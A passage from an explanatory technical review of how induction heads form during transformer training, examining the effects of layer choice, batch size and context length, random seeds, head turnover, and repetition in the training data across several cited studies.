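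The effects in OLMoE are large compared with its total accuracy on this test, but that accuracy was only 4 to 5 per cent, which is a reason for caution. No other model in the study had induction heads that turned into duplicate-token heads.

Xu's explanation is that finding the earlier copy is a step in induction. But the usual circuit has no such step, because its second head looks for a matching label. A duplicate-token head would be a necessary part of the position route, which OLMoE could use only if it had reconstructed positions. The duplicate-token head might instead help the usual circuit indirectly, for instance by marking the current token as a repeat so that later heads rely more on copying. The ablations don't separate these possibilities, but they suggest that searching only for previous-token and induction heads can miss other heads that induction depends on.

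### Could a blurred average be enough?

The three-number model from the theory chapter suggests another possible route. Even with an untrained first layer, the correct label has the largest share of the final item, so a strong enough matching step could in principle use these shares to find the label, without any preference for the previous token.

Suppose a sequence has three item-label pairs and then repeats the second item. The position of that item's label holds a 1/3 share of the item, and the next two positions hold 1/4 and 1/5. If the attention score is the matching strength m times the share, m must be about 30 to put 91 per cent of the attention on the correct label. With perfect previous-token attention, m = 4 gives the same result.

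The required strength grows roughly with the square of the label's position in the text. For a label at position 100, the shares at neighbouring positions differ by only about 1/10,000, and 90 per cent attention requires m to be around 23,000. Repeated items make this harder because their shares add up. In an ordinary transformer, where each position also attends to itself, the earlier item would hold a larger share than its label, so the later head would have to learn not to attend to the item.

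Sharp previous-token attention isn't logically required for very short sequences, but the alternative quickly becomes impractical as sequences get longer, and trained models don't seem to use it even when they could. In their follow-up paper on invariant learning dynamics, Musat and colleagues trained a two-layer model on sequences of four pairs and a final item. They then deleted all the learned weights except those for previous-token attention, matching and copying, and the model still got 75 per cent of the in-context answers right. When they deleted previous-token attention too, this fell to 3 per cent. Deleting matching instead left 5 per cent, and deleting copying left zero. Like other deletions from finished models, these are evidence that the trained model depends on each part, but not that an induction head needs that part in order to form.

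### Which layers form the circuit?

When a model does use a previous-token head, the head needn't be in a particular layer. Musat and colleagues also trained a three-layer model with one head per layer, in which any two layers can form an induction circuit. They varied the starting values of two weights. One controls how strongly layer 2 matches on what layer 1 wrote (the 1–2 match), and the other controls how strongly layer 3 matches on what layer 2 wrote (the 2–3 match).

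| Circuit | Attends to the previous token | Matches and copies | What seems to favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1 and 2 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Strong 1–2 match and strong 2–3 match |
| Layers 1 and 3 | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Strong 1–2 match |
| Layers 2 and 3 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Strong 2–3 match |

The circuit in layers 2 and 3 wins when its own parts start out strong, but the other two circuits also benefit from weights they don't use. For example, the circuit in layers 1 and 3 does better when the match between layers 1 and 2 starts out strong.

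This is probably because the circuits share parts. Two of them need layer 1 to attend to the previous token. As in the three-number model, a strong 1–2 match speeds up that attention, and layer 3 can then also use the resulting previous-token head.

The circuit in layers 2 and 3 competes with both others. It needs layer 2 to attend to the previous token, while the circuit in layers 1 and 2 needs layer 2 to do the matching. Small changes in the starting weights could switch the result between this circuit and either of the others, whereas the boundary between the two that share layer 1 was gradual. Musat and colleagues suggest that a strong 2–3 match helps the circuit in layers 1 and 2 indirectly, by holding back the one in layers 1 and 3. They tentatively interpret their training curves from 12 seeds as support for this.

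The model is much simpler than a language model, with a single head per layer and fixed value matrices. It still clearly shows that a finished circuit can depend on a head that the network didn't have to use. If a network settles on layers 1 and 2, deleting the head in layer 1 destroys the circuit, but the same network could have used layers 2 and 3 if it had started differently. In all three circuits, though, some earlier layer attends to the previous token.

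### The head or the information?

An ordinary transformer seems to usually rely on previous-token heads for information that it could also get in other ways. Smeared keys provide the previous token's identity without a separate head. The position route finds the next token by adding one to a position, so it doesn't need the previous token's identity at the position it looks up. The induction head needs, before it computes its attention, some information about which position comes right after which.

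This doesn't settle whether a language model would learn another route if the usual one were blocked. A direct test would be to mask attention to the previous position in every layer below the one where induction heads are allowed to form. Information in these models only moves forward, and no position lies between two neighbours, so information about A could not reach the next token indirectly. That token's representation could then never encode that A came before it.

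It would be best to run the test on two models, one with absolute positions in its residual stream and one with rotary encoding. The absolute-position model would still have the position route available. If it formed induction heads late and the rotary model formed none, that would mean the rotary model needs previous-token attention to form them, while the absolute-position model only forms them faster with it. If both formed them, the rotary model must have learned to reconstruct positions or found a route that nobody has described yet.

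## Does the transition come at the same point in models of different sizes and seeds?

In models of up to about 7 billion parameters, size and random seed seem to have little effect on when induction heads form. Batch size and context length matter much more. It is harder to predict which heads will perform induction, and the set of heads that do so can change long after the transition.

### Models that shared a training setup

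Olsson and colleagues found the transition at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in models from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. But the models were trained in similar ways. All of them used a context of 8,192 tokens, and those that shared a dataset saw it in the same order. The six full-scale models also processed about a million tokens per update, at least for the first 2.1 billion tokens. If any of these conditions sets the timing, the models would agree whatever their size.

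The agreement is also fairly rough. Snapshots of the full-scale models come at doubling intervals, so most of these models have one at 2.1 billion tokens and the next at 4.3 billion. Olsson and colleagues saved the small models every 50 updates and put their transition at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. These models also used about a million tokens per update. The difference could come from size, slightly different training data, or just the coarse snapshots. The choice of text doesn't seem to matter much, because the transition looked the same when they retrained the small models only on books.

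Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found similar agreement in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They identified the components each model uses for particular tasks, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence about two people. They then measured how strongly the attention heads among these components behaved like induction heads at each checkpoint. In most models, induction appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training.

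The Pythia models also all train on the same data, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update. The public checkpoints nearest the transition are at 1.1, 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens, so a transition at 1.2 billion tokens would be hard to distinguish from one at 2 billion.

Tigges and colleagues suggest that models may learn skills in order of how often they are needed to predict the training data. Models of different sizes would then learn induction at the same point in training because they see the same data. If this frequency were the whole explanation, the number of tokens needed to learn induction should stay about the same when the batch size changes.

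### A law for batch size and context length

Aoyama and colleagues found that the number of tokens a model sees before the transition changes a great deal when the batches change. They trained GPT-2-style models with 50 million, 125 million and 350 million parameters, each on a billion tokens of English web text. Most of the runs used the smallest model, which has two layers. In one series they varied the batch from 4 to 512 sequences with the context fixed at 1,024 tokens, and in another they varied the context from 4 to 2,048 tokens with the batch fixed at 16 sequences. They trained the two larger models in seven setups each, then added six existing Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

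They dated each run by its emergence point, the first bend in the three straight lines they fitted to the best head's prefix-matching curve. In three runs, with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, induction heads never formed, which left 35 runs. A regression on the logarithms of batch size B (in sequences) and context size C (in tokens) gave

updates = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

Each update processes B·C tokens, so the same law in tokens is

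tokens = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

The constant e^13.26 is about 574,000. For Pythia's setup, B^0.37 is about 13 and C^0.62 is about 113, so the law gives 574,000 / (13 × 113), or about 390 updates. The table compares this with the result for a much smaller batch.

| | Pythia's setup | Small-batch setup |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 1,024 | 16 |
| Context size | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per update | 2.1 million | 16,384 |
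| Updates until emergence | 390 | 2,800 |
| Tokens until emergence | 0.8 billion | 46 million |

Pythia's setup needs about a seventh as many updates but 18 times as many tokens, so which setup transitions earlier depends on whether we count updates or tokens.

According to the law, doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates before the transition by 23 per cent and raises the number of tokens by 55 per cent. Doubling the context cuts updates by 35 per cent and raises tokens by 30 per cent. The transition therefore doesn't come after a fixed amount of text or a fixed number of updates, and the frequency of repeats in the data can't by itself explain the timing. A larger batch makes each update more useful by giving a more accurate gradient, but the gain is too small to offset the extra text it uses.

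The law predicts when prefix matching starts to rise, which partly explains why its figure of 0.8 billion tokens is earlier than the 2 billion that Tigges and colleagues report for Pythia. The predicted start depends on the measure. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the same kind of law to the model's accuracy at continuing repeated sequences, the constant was e^16.28 and the exponents were 0.59 for batch size and 0.80 for context. With these values, accuracy starts to improve after about 450 updates in Pythia's setup, soon after prefix matching does. In the small-batch setup it takes about 9,200 updates, more than three times as many as prefix matching.

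### How strong is the evidence that size doesn't matter?

When Aoyama and colleagues included model size in the regression, its exponent was −0.003, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.130 to 0.125. An exponent of zero would mean no effect. Size didn't significantly predict any of their other measures either.

This rules out a large effect of size but not a moderate one. The models range from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, a factor of 140, which is about two orders of magnitude rather than the more than three the paper describes. Over that range, the confidence interval is consistent with the largest model needing anywhere from about half to nearly twice as many updates as the smallest. Above 350 million parameters, the evidence comes only from Pythia, where all the models have the same batch size and context and each comes from a single run. These models therefore can't be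 used to test, for example, whether size matters more with small batches than with large ones.

The paper's correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed emergence points also makes the law look more precise than it is. Aoyama and colleagues calculated it in tokens, so both points are a number of updates multiplied by B·C, the number of tokens per update, which varies by a factor of several thousand between runs. Even a rule that predicted the same number of updates for every run would produce a strong correlation.

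Their cross-validation is a better test. They fitted the law to 28 runs, predicted the number of updates for the other 7, and repeated this five times with different runs held out. The law explained 77 to 93 per cent of the variation in the held-out runs, which is still good for a formula with two inputs.

### Three seeds in six setups

Aoyama and colleagues trained six of their setups with two more random seeds each to see how much the timing of emergence depends on chance. The table shows the average number of updates until emergence, converted from what appear to be base-ten logarithms. The spread is one standard deviation across the three seeds.

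| Batch size | Context size | Updates, average of three seeds | Spread | Updates according to the law | Tokens, average of three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 15% | 15,600 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 16% | 6,600 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 7% | 2,800 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 2% | 1,800 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 5% | 1,300 | 127 million |
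| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 8% | 780 | 426 million |

The seed makes very little difference to timing in these runs. Emergence times differ by 2 to 16 per cent between seeds, but by a factor of 25 in updates and 20 in tokens between setups. The differences between seeds could be somewhat larger than the table suggests, because the checkpoints are far apart late in training. In the bottom row, emergence comes at about 430 million tokens, where checkpoints are 100 million tokens, or about 190 updates, apart. The 8 per cent spread there is only 65 updates, so the fitted lines locate the bend more precisely than the checkpoints can confirm.

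The table also shows that the benefit of larger updates shrinks as they grow, whereas a power law assumes that each doubling helps by the same proportion. Under the law, increasing the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens should cut the number of updates by 35 per cent, but it cut the number by only 11 per cent. Increasing the batch from 128 to 512 should cut it by 40 per cent, but cut it by 16 per cent. Aoyama and colleagues also note that the emergence point changes little beyond a batch of 128.

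They connect this with the critical batch size, beyond which a larger batch improves the gradient too little to make up for having fewer updates. With a context of 1,024 tokens and a fixed budget of a billion training tokens, increasing the batch size lowered the final loss up to a batch of 64 and raised it after that. Induction heads kept forming in fewer updates even as the loss rose, so forming them in fewer updates doesn't necessarily mean that a model is training better.

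### Where the law fails

The law works well for the models it was fitted to, but less well for two others described earlier. Olsson and colleagues' small models had a context of 8,192 tokens and about a million tokens per update, or roughly 128 sequences per batch. The law predicts that their transition would come at about 360 updates, or 0.4 billion tokens, but it came at 1 to 3 billion tokens.

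One likely reason is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Olsson and colleagues raised it gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, so at 0.4 billion the warm-up was only about a quarter finished. In Aoyama and colleagues' runs, the warm-up took 1 per cent of training, or about 10 million tokens. The 8,192-token context is also four times the longest one used to fit the law, and the benefit of longer contexts had started to shrink at 2,048.

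The law also doesn't match the two-layer model that Hoogland and colleagues followed through five stages. That model processed about 100,000 tokens per update. For any context between 64 and 2,048 tokens, the law predicts emergence after 1,200 to 2,900 updates, but prefix matching rose from about update 8,500. With 3 million parameters and no MLPs, the model differs from the fitted models in several ways, so it's hard to say what caused the delay.

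In both cases the transition came several times later than predicted. The law leaves out the learning rate, the warm-up, the tokenizer and the architecture, and at least one of these probably matters about as much as batch size. For a new training run, the exponents may be more useful than the constant, because they estimate how the timing will shift if only the batch size or the context length changes, as long as neither is already large.

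### Do longer contexts speed up induction or delay it?

On natural text, the transition came after fewer updates when contexts were longer. But according to Aoyama and colleagues, Zucchet and colleagues (2025) found that longer contexts delayed emergence in an associative-recall task, in which the model sees a list of pairs and must retrieve the partner of one item. In the three-number theory of Muşat and colleagues, longer contexts also delay the transition, because the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the number of pairs in the context.

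The theory is stated in updates, and in updates the results still disagree, even though longer contexts do delay the transition on natural text if we count tokens.

In Muşat and colleagues' task, a longer context contains more pairs, and so more wrong answers to choose from, but the model still gets only one question per sequence to learn from. More text per update also can't make the gradient more accurate, because the theory already uses the exact average gradient. On natural text, by contrast, the model predicts every token, so a longer context gives it more predictions to learn from and more repeated pairs.

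Aoyama and colleagues propose that a longer context has three effects when a model trains on natural text. It adds tokens to each update and adds repeats, which both help, but it also makes the right token harder to find, because there are more candidates and the right one may be further back. They think the two helpful effects dominate at first and then wear off, after which the added difficulty matters more. A recall task mainly shows this difficulty.

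The shrinking benefit between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens fits this explanation. In a separate series with a batch size of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, they saw signs that emergence came later at the longest contexts. They say it is unclear whether this reversal would appear in other setups or whether retrieval difficulty caused it.

As part of the explanation, Aoyama and colleagues suspect that the supply of repeats levels off in long contexts, but their counts for the web text they trained on show no sign of this. As the context doubled from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, the share of tokens that had already appeared in it rose from 46 to 53 per cent. Of these repeated tokens, the share followed by the same token as before rose from 14 to 17 per cent, a bigger increase than for any of the four previous doublings. If the benefit of repeats does wear off, it is probably because additional repeats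 teach the model less rather than because there are too few of them.

The law can also give a rough estimate of how context length affects the transition, apart from adding tokens. If we double the context and halve the batch, which keeps the tokens per update the same, the number of updates needed changes by a factor of 2^0.37 / 2^0.62, a fall of about 16 per cent. The number of tokens falls by the same percentage, so longer contexts would bring the transition slightly earlier by either count. This estimate is shaky because when Aoyama and colleagues fitted the law to just the six setups with three seeds each, the exponents averaged 0.47 and 0.59, which would make the fall only 8 per cent.

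A direct test would hold the number of tokens per update fixed and vary only the context length, on both natural text and a recall task. If the proposed explanation is right, longer contexts should help at first on natural text and hurt throughout on the recall task.

### The function stays while the heads change

The heads that carry out induction may be hard to predict even when the timing is predictable. Xu compared the heads that passed the test for induction when a circuit first appeared with those that passed it at the end of training. The overlap score, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.33 in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B and 0.29 in OLMoE. It stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 for selectivity cut-offs from 30 to 100.

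The changes in some individual heads are large. The table gives their selectivity for the induction target, where Xu's usual cut-off is 50.

| Model | Head | When the circuit first appeared | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Layer 4, head 4 | 172 | 182 |
| Pythia 1B | Layer 5, head 7 | 164 | about 50 |
| Pythia 1B | Layer 7, head 0 | below the cut-off | 113 |
| OLMo 1B | Layer 12, head 8 | 1 | 56 |
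| OLMoE | Layer 7, head 15 | 165 | 3 |
| OLMoE | Layer 9, head 8 | 25 | 165 |

An overlap of one third can result from replacing heads or from only adding them. In Pythia and OLMoE, some heads dropped out and others replaced them, while OLMo only added heads. A circuit that starts with one head and gains two would have an overlap of 0.33 without losing any. The sets are also small, so one head can change the overlap a lot. If a three-head circuit swaps one head for another, the overlap falls to 0.5.

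Xu also found that two thirds of the final induction heads were already present after 6 billion tokens in Pythia, 10 billion in OLMo and 41 billion in OLMoE, which is at most 2 per cent of training. This is compatible with the low overlap, since the early set can contain most of the final heads along with others that later stop doing induction. By contrast, no head that became an attention sink in any of the three models stopped being one. The number of sinks grew, for example from 4 to 176 in OLMoE.

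These comparisons begin some time after the transition, at 6.3 billion tokens in Pythia and 20 billion in OLMoE. Some of the earliest induction heads may have been replaced by then, so we don't know how much the final circuit has in common with the first one.

Tigges and colleagues saw similar changes in other kinds of head. In Pythia 160M, one head began copying names to the end of a sentence after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model still did the task well. In this task, at least, the model's method was much more stable than the heads that carried it out. The researchers measured how much of the model's performance depended on each step of the method. These measures generally stayed above 50 per cent once the circuit had formed, with no sharp change when individual heads dropped out.

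Xu reports that the heads performing the same function also varied across six runs of a 51-million-parameter model with different seeds. The starting weights probably explain much of this variation, since models that inherited a working circuit in the transfer experiments mostly kept using the same heads for it.

Replacements like these make it risky to date a circuit by the strongest heads in the finished model. In Pythia 1B, for example, tracing layer 7, head 0 back through training would date induction to well after the model could first do it. Testing every head at every checkpoint is safer.

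### Models above 7 billion parameters

Much less is known about larger models. Olsson and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model is the only one above 7 billion parameters in these studies whose induction heads have been dated. They formed within the general window, but with so few snapshots of a single run, a shift of 50 per cent either way would have been hard to detect.

Tigges and colleagues tested Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters on tasks but did not look for the circuits inside them, to save computing time. On the task of choosing the right name, which relies partly on induction heads, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest. The 6.9 and 12 billion parameter models learned at about the same pace as the 160-million-parameter model. This is only indirect evidence about induction, because the task also needs several other kinds of head, but it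 gives no reason to expect that very large models form induction heads sooner.

How large models are trained may add more uncertainty than their size. For a run with 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens in each update, or about 17 million tokens, the law predicts the transition after about 130 updates and 2 billion tokens, which could easily fall within the learning-rate warm-up. But the benefit of larger updates was already shrinking in Aoyama and colleagues' runs. If the transition needed at least about 400 updates, the law's figure for Pythia, it would come at nearly 7 billion tokens instead.

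## How do repetition and burstiness in the data shift or prevent the transition?

Induction heads form only if the training data contain enough repetition. When repeated patterns are too rare, or when a recurring token is seldom followed by the same token as before, a model can train on a billion tokens without forming an induction head. Once there is enough repetition for induction heads to form, adding more makes the transition steeper. Theory suggests that the transition should also start earlier, but the evidence on natural text is weak.

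### Bursty sequences of characters

The idea comes from work on image labelling. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained a 12-layer transformer on sequences of eight Omniglot characters, each followed by its label, and then a ninth character for the model to label. Only the ninth label counted towards the loss. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either copy the label from the context, if the character had already appeared there (in-context learning), or remember it from earlier sequences (in-weights learning).

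The training data mixed two kinds of sequence. In a bursty sequence, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight. Another character appeared three times too, so that the model couldn't just answer with the most common label. The other sequences contained random characters from a set of about 1,600, so the ninth character appeared among the first eight only about 0.5 per cent of the time. The share of bursty sequences therefore determined how often the model could answer by copying a label from the context.

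Chan and colleagues tested in-context learning with two characters that the model had never seen, showing each four times and labelling them 0 and 1 at random. They tested in-weights learning with familiar characters that did not appear in the context. Models trained on a larger share of bursty sequences did better on the in-context test and worse on the in-weights test. Some models relied on the context early in training and later shifted towards remembered labels.

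In-context learning needed many different characters as well as burstiness. Recurrent networks with as many parameters as the transformer didn't learn in context from the same data.

These tests measured accuracy and did not look for induction heads. Reddy reproduced the effects in the small attention-only network where previous-token attention and matching both rise at the transition. Aoyama and colleagues credit Reddy with turning burstiness into a continuous variable. According to Musat and colleagues, burstiness also helps the three-number version of Reddy's network learn.

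### How often a token recurs, and what follows it

Burstiness is harder to define for ordinary text, where the model predicts every token and a recurring word can have a new successor each time. Aoyama and colleagues replaced it with two quantities:

- Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the context.
- Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that have the same successor as before.

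Here is how both work for the text "Mrs Dursley saw Mrs Dursley and Mrs Potter".

| Position | Token | Already seen? | Same successor as before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | no | |
| 2 | Dursley | no | |
| 3 | saw | no | |
| 4 | Mrs | yes | yes, "Dursley" |
| 5 | Dursley | yes | no, "and" instead of "saw" |
| 6 | and | no | |
| 7 | Mrs | yes | no, "Potter" instead of "Dursley" |
| 8 | Potter | no | |

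Three of the eight tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 3/8. One of those three is followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 1/3. Multiplying the two gives 1/8, the share of positions where copying the token that followed last time would be correct. Bursty sequences in the labelling task raise frequency and reliability together, so that task can't show which one matters more.

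Aoyama and colleagues varied frequency and reliability separately by generating artificial text and training 60 two-layer models, one for each combination of ten frequencies and six reliabilities. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000, sampled from the bigram statistics of web text. The first half of each sequence contained no repeats, and the target frequency and reliability applied only to the second half.

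No induction heads formed at a reliability of 0.1, whatever the frequency. At a frequency of 0.1, they formed when reliability was 0.3 or higher but not when it was 0.2. The number of repeated pairs can't explain this by itself. About 9 per cent of the tokens in the second half should complete a repeated pair at a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, yet no induction head formed. One did form at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, where the figure is only 3 per cent.

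They then fitted an S-shaped function to the best prefix-matching score at the end of training. With F for frequency and R for reliability, it is

score = σ(4.299 · (0.472·ln F + 1.251·ln R + 2.322))

where σ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The boundary is where the score equals one half, and solving for R gives

R = 0.156 × F^−0.378

| Frequency | Reliability on the boundary | Comparison with the trained models |
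|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 | The highest reliability tested was 0.9, where the fitted score is only 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | Heads formed at 0.3 and above, but not at 0.1 or 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | No heads formed at 0.1 |

The curve is slightly too strict in the middle row. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, the fitted score is 0.24, although Aoyama and colleagues count that model as having an induction head. Reliability still clearly matters more than frequency. When reliability halves, frequency has to rise about sixfold to stay on the boundary.

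More repetition didn't always produce a stronger circuit. With both values at 0.9, the best head attended very accurately to the right token, but the heads' direct effect on that token's logit was weaker than in some models trained on less repetitive text.

### Why does reliability count for more?

Part of the answer is probably how much copying lowers the loss. Suppose that a model without induction gives the old successor a probability of p. If the model learns to predict it with probability R instead, it saves on average

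R·ln(R/p) + (1 − R)·ln((1 − R)/(1 − p))

nats per repeated token. With p = 0.03, the saving is 0.05 nats at a reliability of 0.1 and 0.46 nats at 0.3. So tripling reliability makes each repeat almost nine times as valuable, while tripling frequency only triples the number of repeats.

This explains the direction of the effect but not its full size, since on the fitted curve tripling reliability has the same effect as an 18-fold increase in frequency. Some of the difference may come from how the artificial text was made. In the published procedure, a repeated token is followed by the same token as before with a probability equal to the target reliability. That next token is also a repeat and can lead to another, so high reliability produces runs of repeats. With a target frequency of 0.01 and a reliability of 0.9, about 7 per cent of the tokens in the second half should be repeats, rather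 than the target of 1 per cent.

After this correction, repeated pairs would still be about twice as common in the text that produced no induction head (9 per cent) as in the text that did (4 per cent).

### Natural text falls below the boundary

On natural text, Aoyama and colleagues found no induction heads in models with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens. More than 95 per cent of chunks that short contained no repeated pair. The model with the 16-token context trained for 3.9 million updates, and the batch-and-context law would put its transition at about 37,000, so too little training doesn't explain the result.

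Short contexts also limit learning in other ways, so a second experiment kept the context at 64 tokens and changed only the text. The researchers selected chunks of natural text so that a chosen share contained at least one repeated pair. At 30 per cent, no induction heads formed. Above that, a higher share made the rise steeper and the final score higher, but it did not significantly move the emergence point. The correlation was −0.64, in the direction of earlier emergence at higher shares. With only a handful of runs, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate shift.

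Induction heads don't form below a certain level of repetition in either artificial or natural text, but that level differs between the two. The table compares the web text used in these experiments with the boundary from the artificial text.

| Context size | Frequency | Reliability | Reliability on the boundary | Induction heads on natural text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.48 | No |
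| 32 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.37 | Weak at most |
| 64 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 1,024 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.21 | Yes |

In every row, natural text falls on the side of the boundary where induction heads should not form, yet they form in the last two. The curve comes from 64-token sequences, so only the third row is comparable, and even there the targets covered only the second half of each sequence. For the second half of a natural 64-token chunk, the frequency is about 0.24 and the reliability is about 0.08, whereas the curve would require 0.27.

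The most likely reason is that the two averages hide how unevenly natural text repeats. In the artificial text, every repeated token had the same chance of keeping its successor. In real text, a repeated first name often helps a lot in predicting the next word, while a repeated "the" helps little. If one repeat in ten had a reliability of 0.7 and the rest had none, the average would be only 0.07, but a model that could tell them apart would benefit greatly from copying. Reliability also varies between chunks, with a standard deviation at 64 tokens of 0.09, which is larger than the mean. This unevenness is close to what burstiness originally meant.

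Reliability also varies by corpus. It averages 0.54 in 1,024-token sequences from the Pile, Pythia's training corpus, which is almost four times the average for the web text. The reliability of Pythia's data was therefore probably well above the level needed for induction heads to form.

Repetition might not be sufficient either. In another experiment, Aoyama and colleagues made each token independent of the one before it, apart from the imposed repeats. Even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9, no head reached a high prefix-matching score. But these models could often continue repeated sequences, and some heads raised the right token's logit. The models may have been doing induction in a way that the prefix-matching score doesn't detect. Lasting bigram statistics can't be a general requirement, because Li's small models formed ordinary induction heads without them.

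### How extra copies strengthen the gradient

Musat and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the gradient on the induction circuit grows in proportion to burstiness. Their input is a context of n pairs followed by a single item, and the burstiness b is the number of times the pair that holds the answer appears in the context. With b = 2, the input might be "a b, g h, a b, a", and the answer is "b".

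The gradient is a sum of contributions from the pairs in the context. Unrelated pairs contribute nothing on average, because their tokens have no consistent relation to the final item or the answer. The b relevant pairs all contribute the same amount, because they contain the same two tokens. Each contribution is also proportional to the attention that the pair receives, so the total is roughly proportional to

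b / (b·e^r + (n − b)·e^d)

where r is the attention score of a relevant pair and d that of an unrelated one. If unrelated pairs far outnumber relevant ones, the denominator hardly changes when b does, and the gradient is proportional to b. The relative error is of the order of b/n.

That condition matters. If a partly trained head gives each relevant pair ten times as much attention as an unrelated one, three copies in a context of 1,000 pairs give 2.95 times the gradient of one copy. In a context of eight pairs, they give only about 1.5 times the gradient, because the copies take attention from each other. The bursty sequences of Chan and colleagues have three relevant pairs out of eight, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the experiment that inspired it.

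The proof also assumes that the tokens are new in every sequence, so the model can't memorise the answer. It further assumes that every copy of the relevant pair is identical, which makes repeats of the final item perfectly reliable in the sense used for text. The theorem doesn't cover unreliable repeats, which would push the model towards a wrong answer.

The factor b applies equally to previous-token attention, matching and copying. If it held throughout training, all three would develop b times as fast, and the transition would come b times sooner with its parts in the same order. In practice, the speed-up should shrink as the head learns to favour the relevant pairs. The theorem compares gradients at the same weights and doesn't predict training times, and Musat and colleagues trained their two- and three-layer models with only one copy of each pair. They cite *The emergence of sparse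 attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that burstiness speeds up learning in one-layer transformers.

The ratio b/n may also help explain why longer contexts delay the transition in recall tasks. In the task of Zucchet and colleagues, b stays at 1 as the context grows. The plateau before the transition grew in proportion to the number of pairs raised to the power 2.25, so doubling the pairs made it almost five times as long. In natural text, b can grow with n.

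The natural-text experiment fits the theorem less well. If more repeats strengthened every part of the circuit from the beginning, the transition should have started earlier as well as risen faster. Perhaps the start depends mostly on what the model can learn from any text. Previous-token attention, for example, also helps to predict common three-token sequences, so it could develop at its usual pace in text with few repeats. Repetition would then mainly affect the prefix matching that follows. If so, previous-token scores should rise at the same time in all of those runs, and only the prefix-matching scores should differ.

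### Which training samples help?

Instead of changing the statistics of a whole dataset, one can ask which samples help a particular head. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimate how much a head's score would change if one training sample counted slightly more:

influence = −∇L(z)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇f

Here L(z) is the loss on sample z, f measures how well the head performs, and H describes the curvature of the loss. The method uses only the head's own weights, so the estimate misses any indirect effect a sample has on an induction head by strengthening a previous-token head.

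The researchers scored the influence of all the training data in a window around the point where induction heads form, using Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. They then repeated that stretch of training with changes to at most 10 per cent of the samples. Removing the most influential samples delayed or weakened induction heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating random samples had almost no effect. Previous-token heads responded in the same way when the researchers changed the samples that most influenced them. Changing the data for induction heads also changed the models' in-context learning scores.

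The most helpful samples were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX, code, database rows and strings of repeated nonsense. The top tenth of samples accounted for up to half the total positive influence. Different induction heads in the same model benefited from many of the same samples.

Chen and colleagues also used a language model to extract patterns from the 2,000 most influential samples and write programs that generate similar text. Adding this text raised induction scores at the end of the window by 10 to 16 per cent. In the 160-million-parameter model, patterns from the 14-million-parameter model raised the score from 0.508 to 0.558, while the larger model's own patterns raised it only to 0.521. So what makes a sample useful seems to depend little on model size, at least in this range.

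But repetitive text had diminishing returns. In the smallest model, synthetic samples worked better than the same number of influential natural ones up to 50,000 samples, but worse at 100,000. Chen and colleagues suspect the synthetic samples became too similar.

### Is the transition triggered, or does it build up?

Chen and colleagues found no sign that the sudden transition had a sudden cause, such as a batch with unusually useful examples. The influential samples were spread evenly over the steps they examined. This is only weak evidence, because they scored only the window around the transition, and because Pythia's training text is shuffled, so repetitive documents would be spread evenly whatever caused the transition.

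Their swapping experiment is more informative. They replaced the influential samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500, when the heads were forming, with influential samples from steps 1,000 to 1,100, 1,300 to 1,400 or 1,900 to 2,000. All three replacements worked better than random samples. The transition therefore doesn't seem to need particular samples at a particular moment, although influential samples still speed it up.

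In another test, Chen and colleagues blocked the gradients of 95 per cent of the samples in the window, chosen at random, and the induction score still rose noticeably. They conclude that induction builds up steadily, and that the transition happens once the model has seen a critical number of tokens.

The first half of that conclusion is convincing, but the second is hard to reconcile with the batch-size results. Aoyama and colleagues saw the transition at between 21 million and 426 million tokens, depending on batch and context size, so there is no single critical number of tokens. The blocking experiment is also evidence against a critical number. Losing 95 per cent of the tokens to blocking is much like using a batch one twentieth the size, which by the batch-and-context law needs only about three times as many updates. If progress depended only on the number of tokens, it would need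 about twenty times as many.

Progress probably builds up in the weights. The output can rise suddenly without any change in the data, as in the earlier example with three parts that multiply. Useful samples make the parts grow faster, which shortens the wait before the rise.

This picture explains delays better than it explains why some data never produce induction heads. In the Pythia experiments, models trained with and without the influential samples eventually reached similar scores, since the remaining data still had plenty of repetition. On the artificial text, models below the boundary had no induction heads even after a billion tokens, nearly fifty times as many as a model with the same context length needed on natural text. If the heads were only delayed, the delay would have to be very long.

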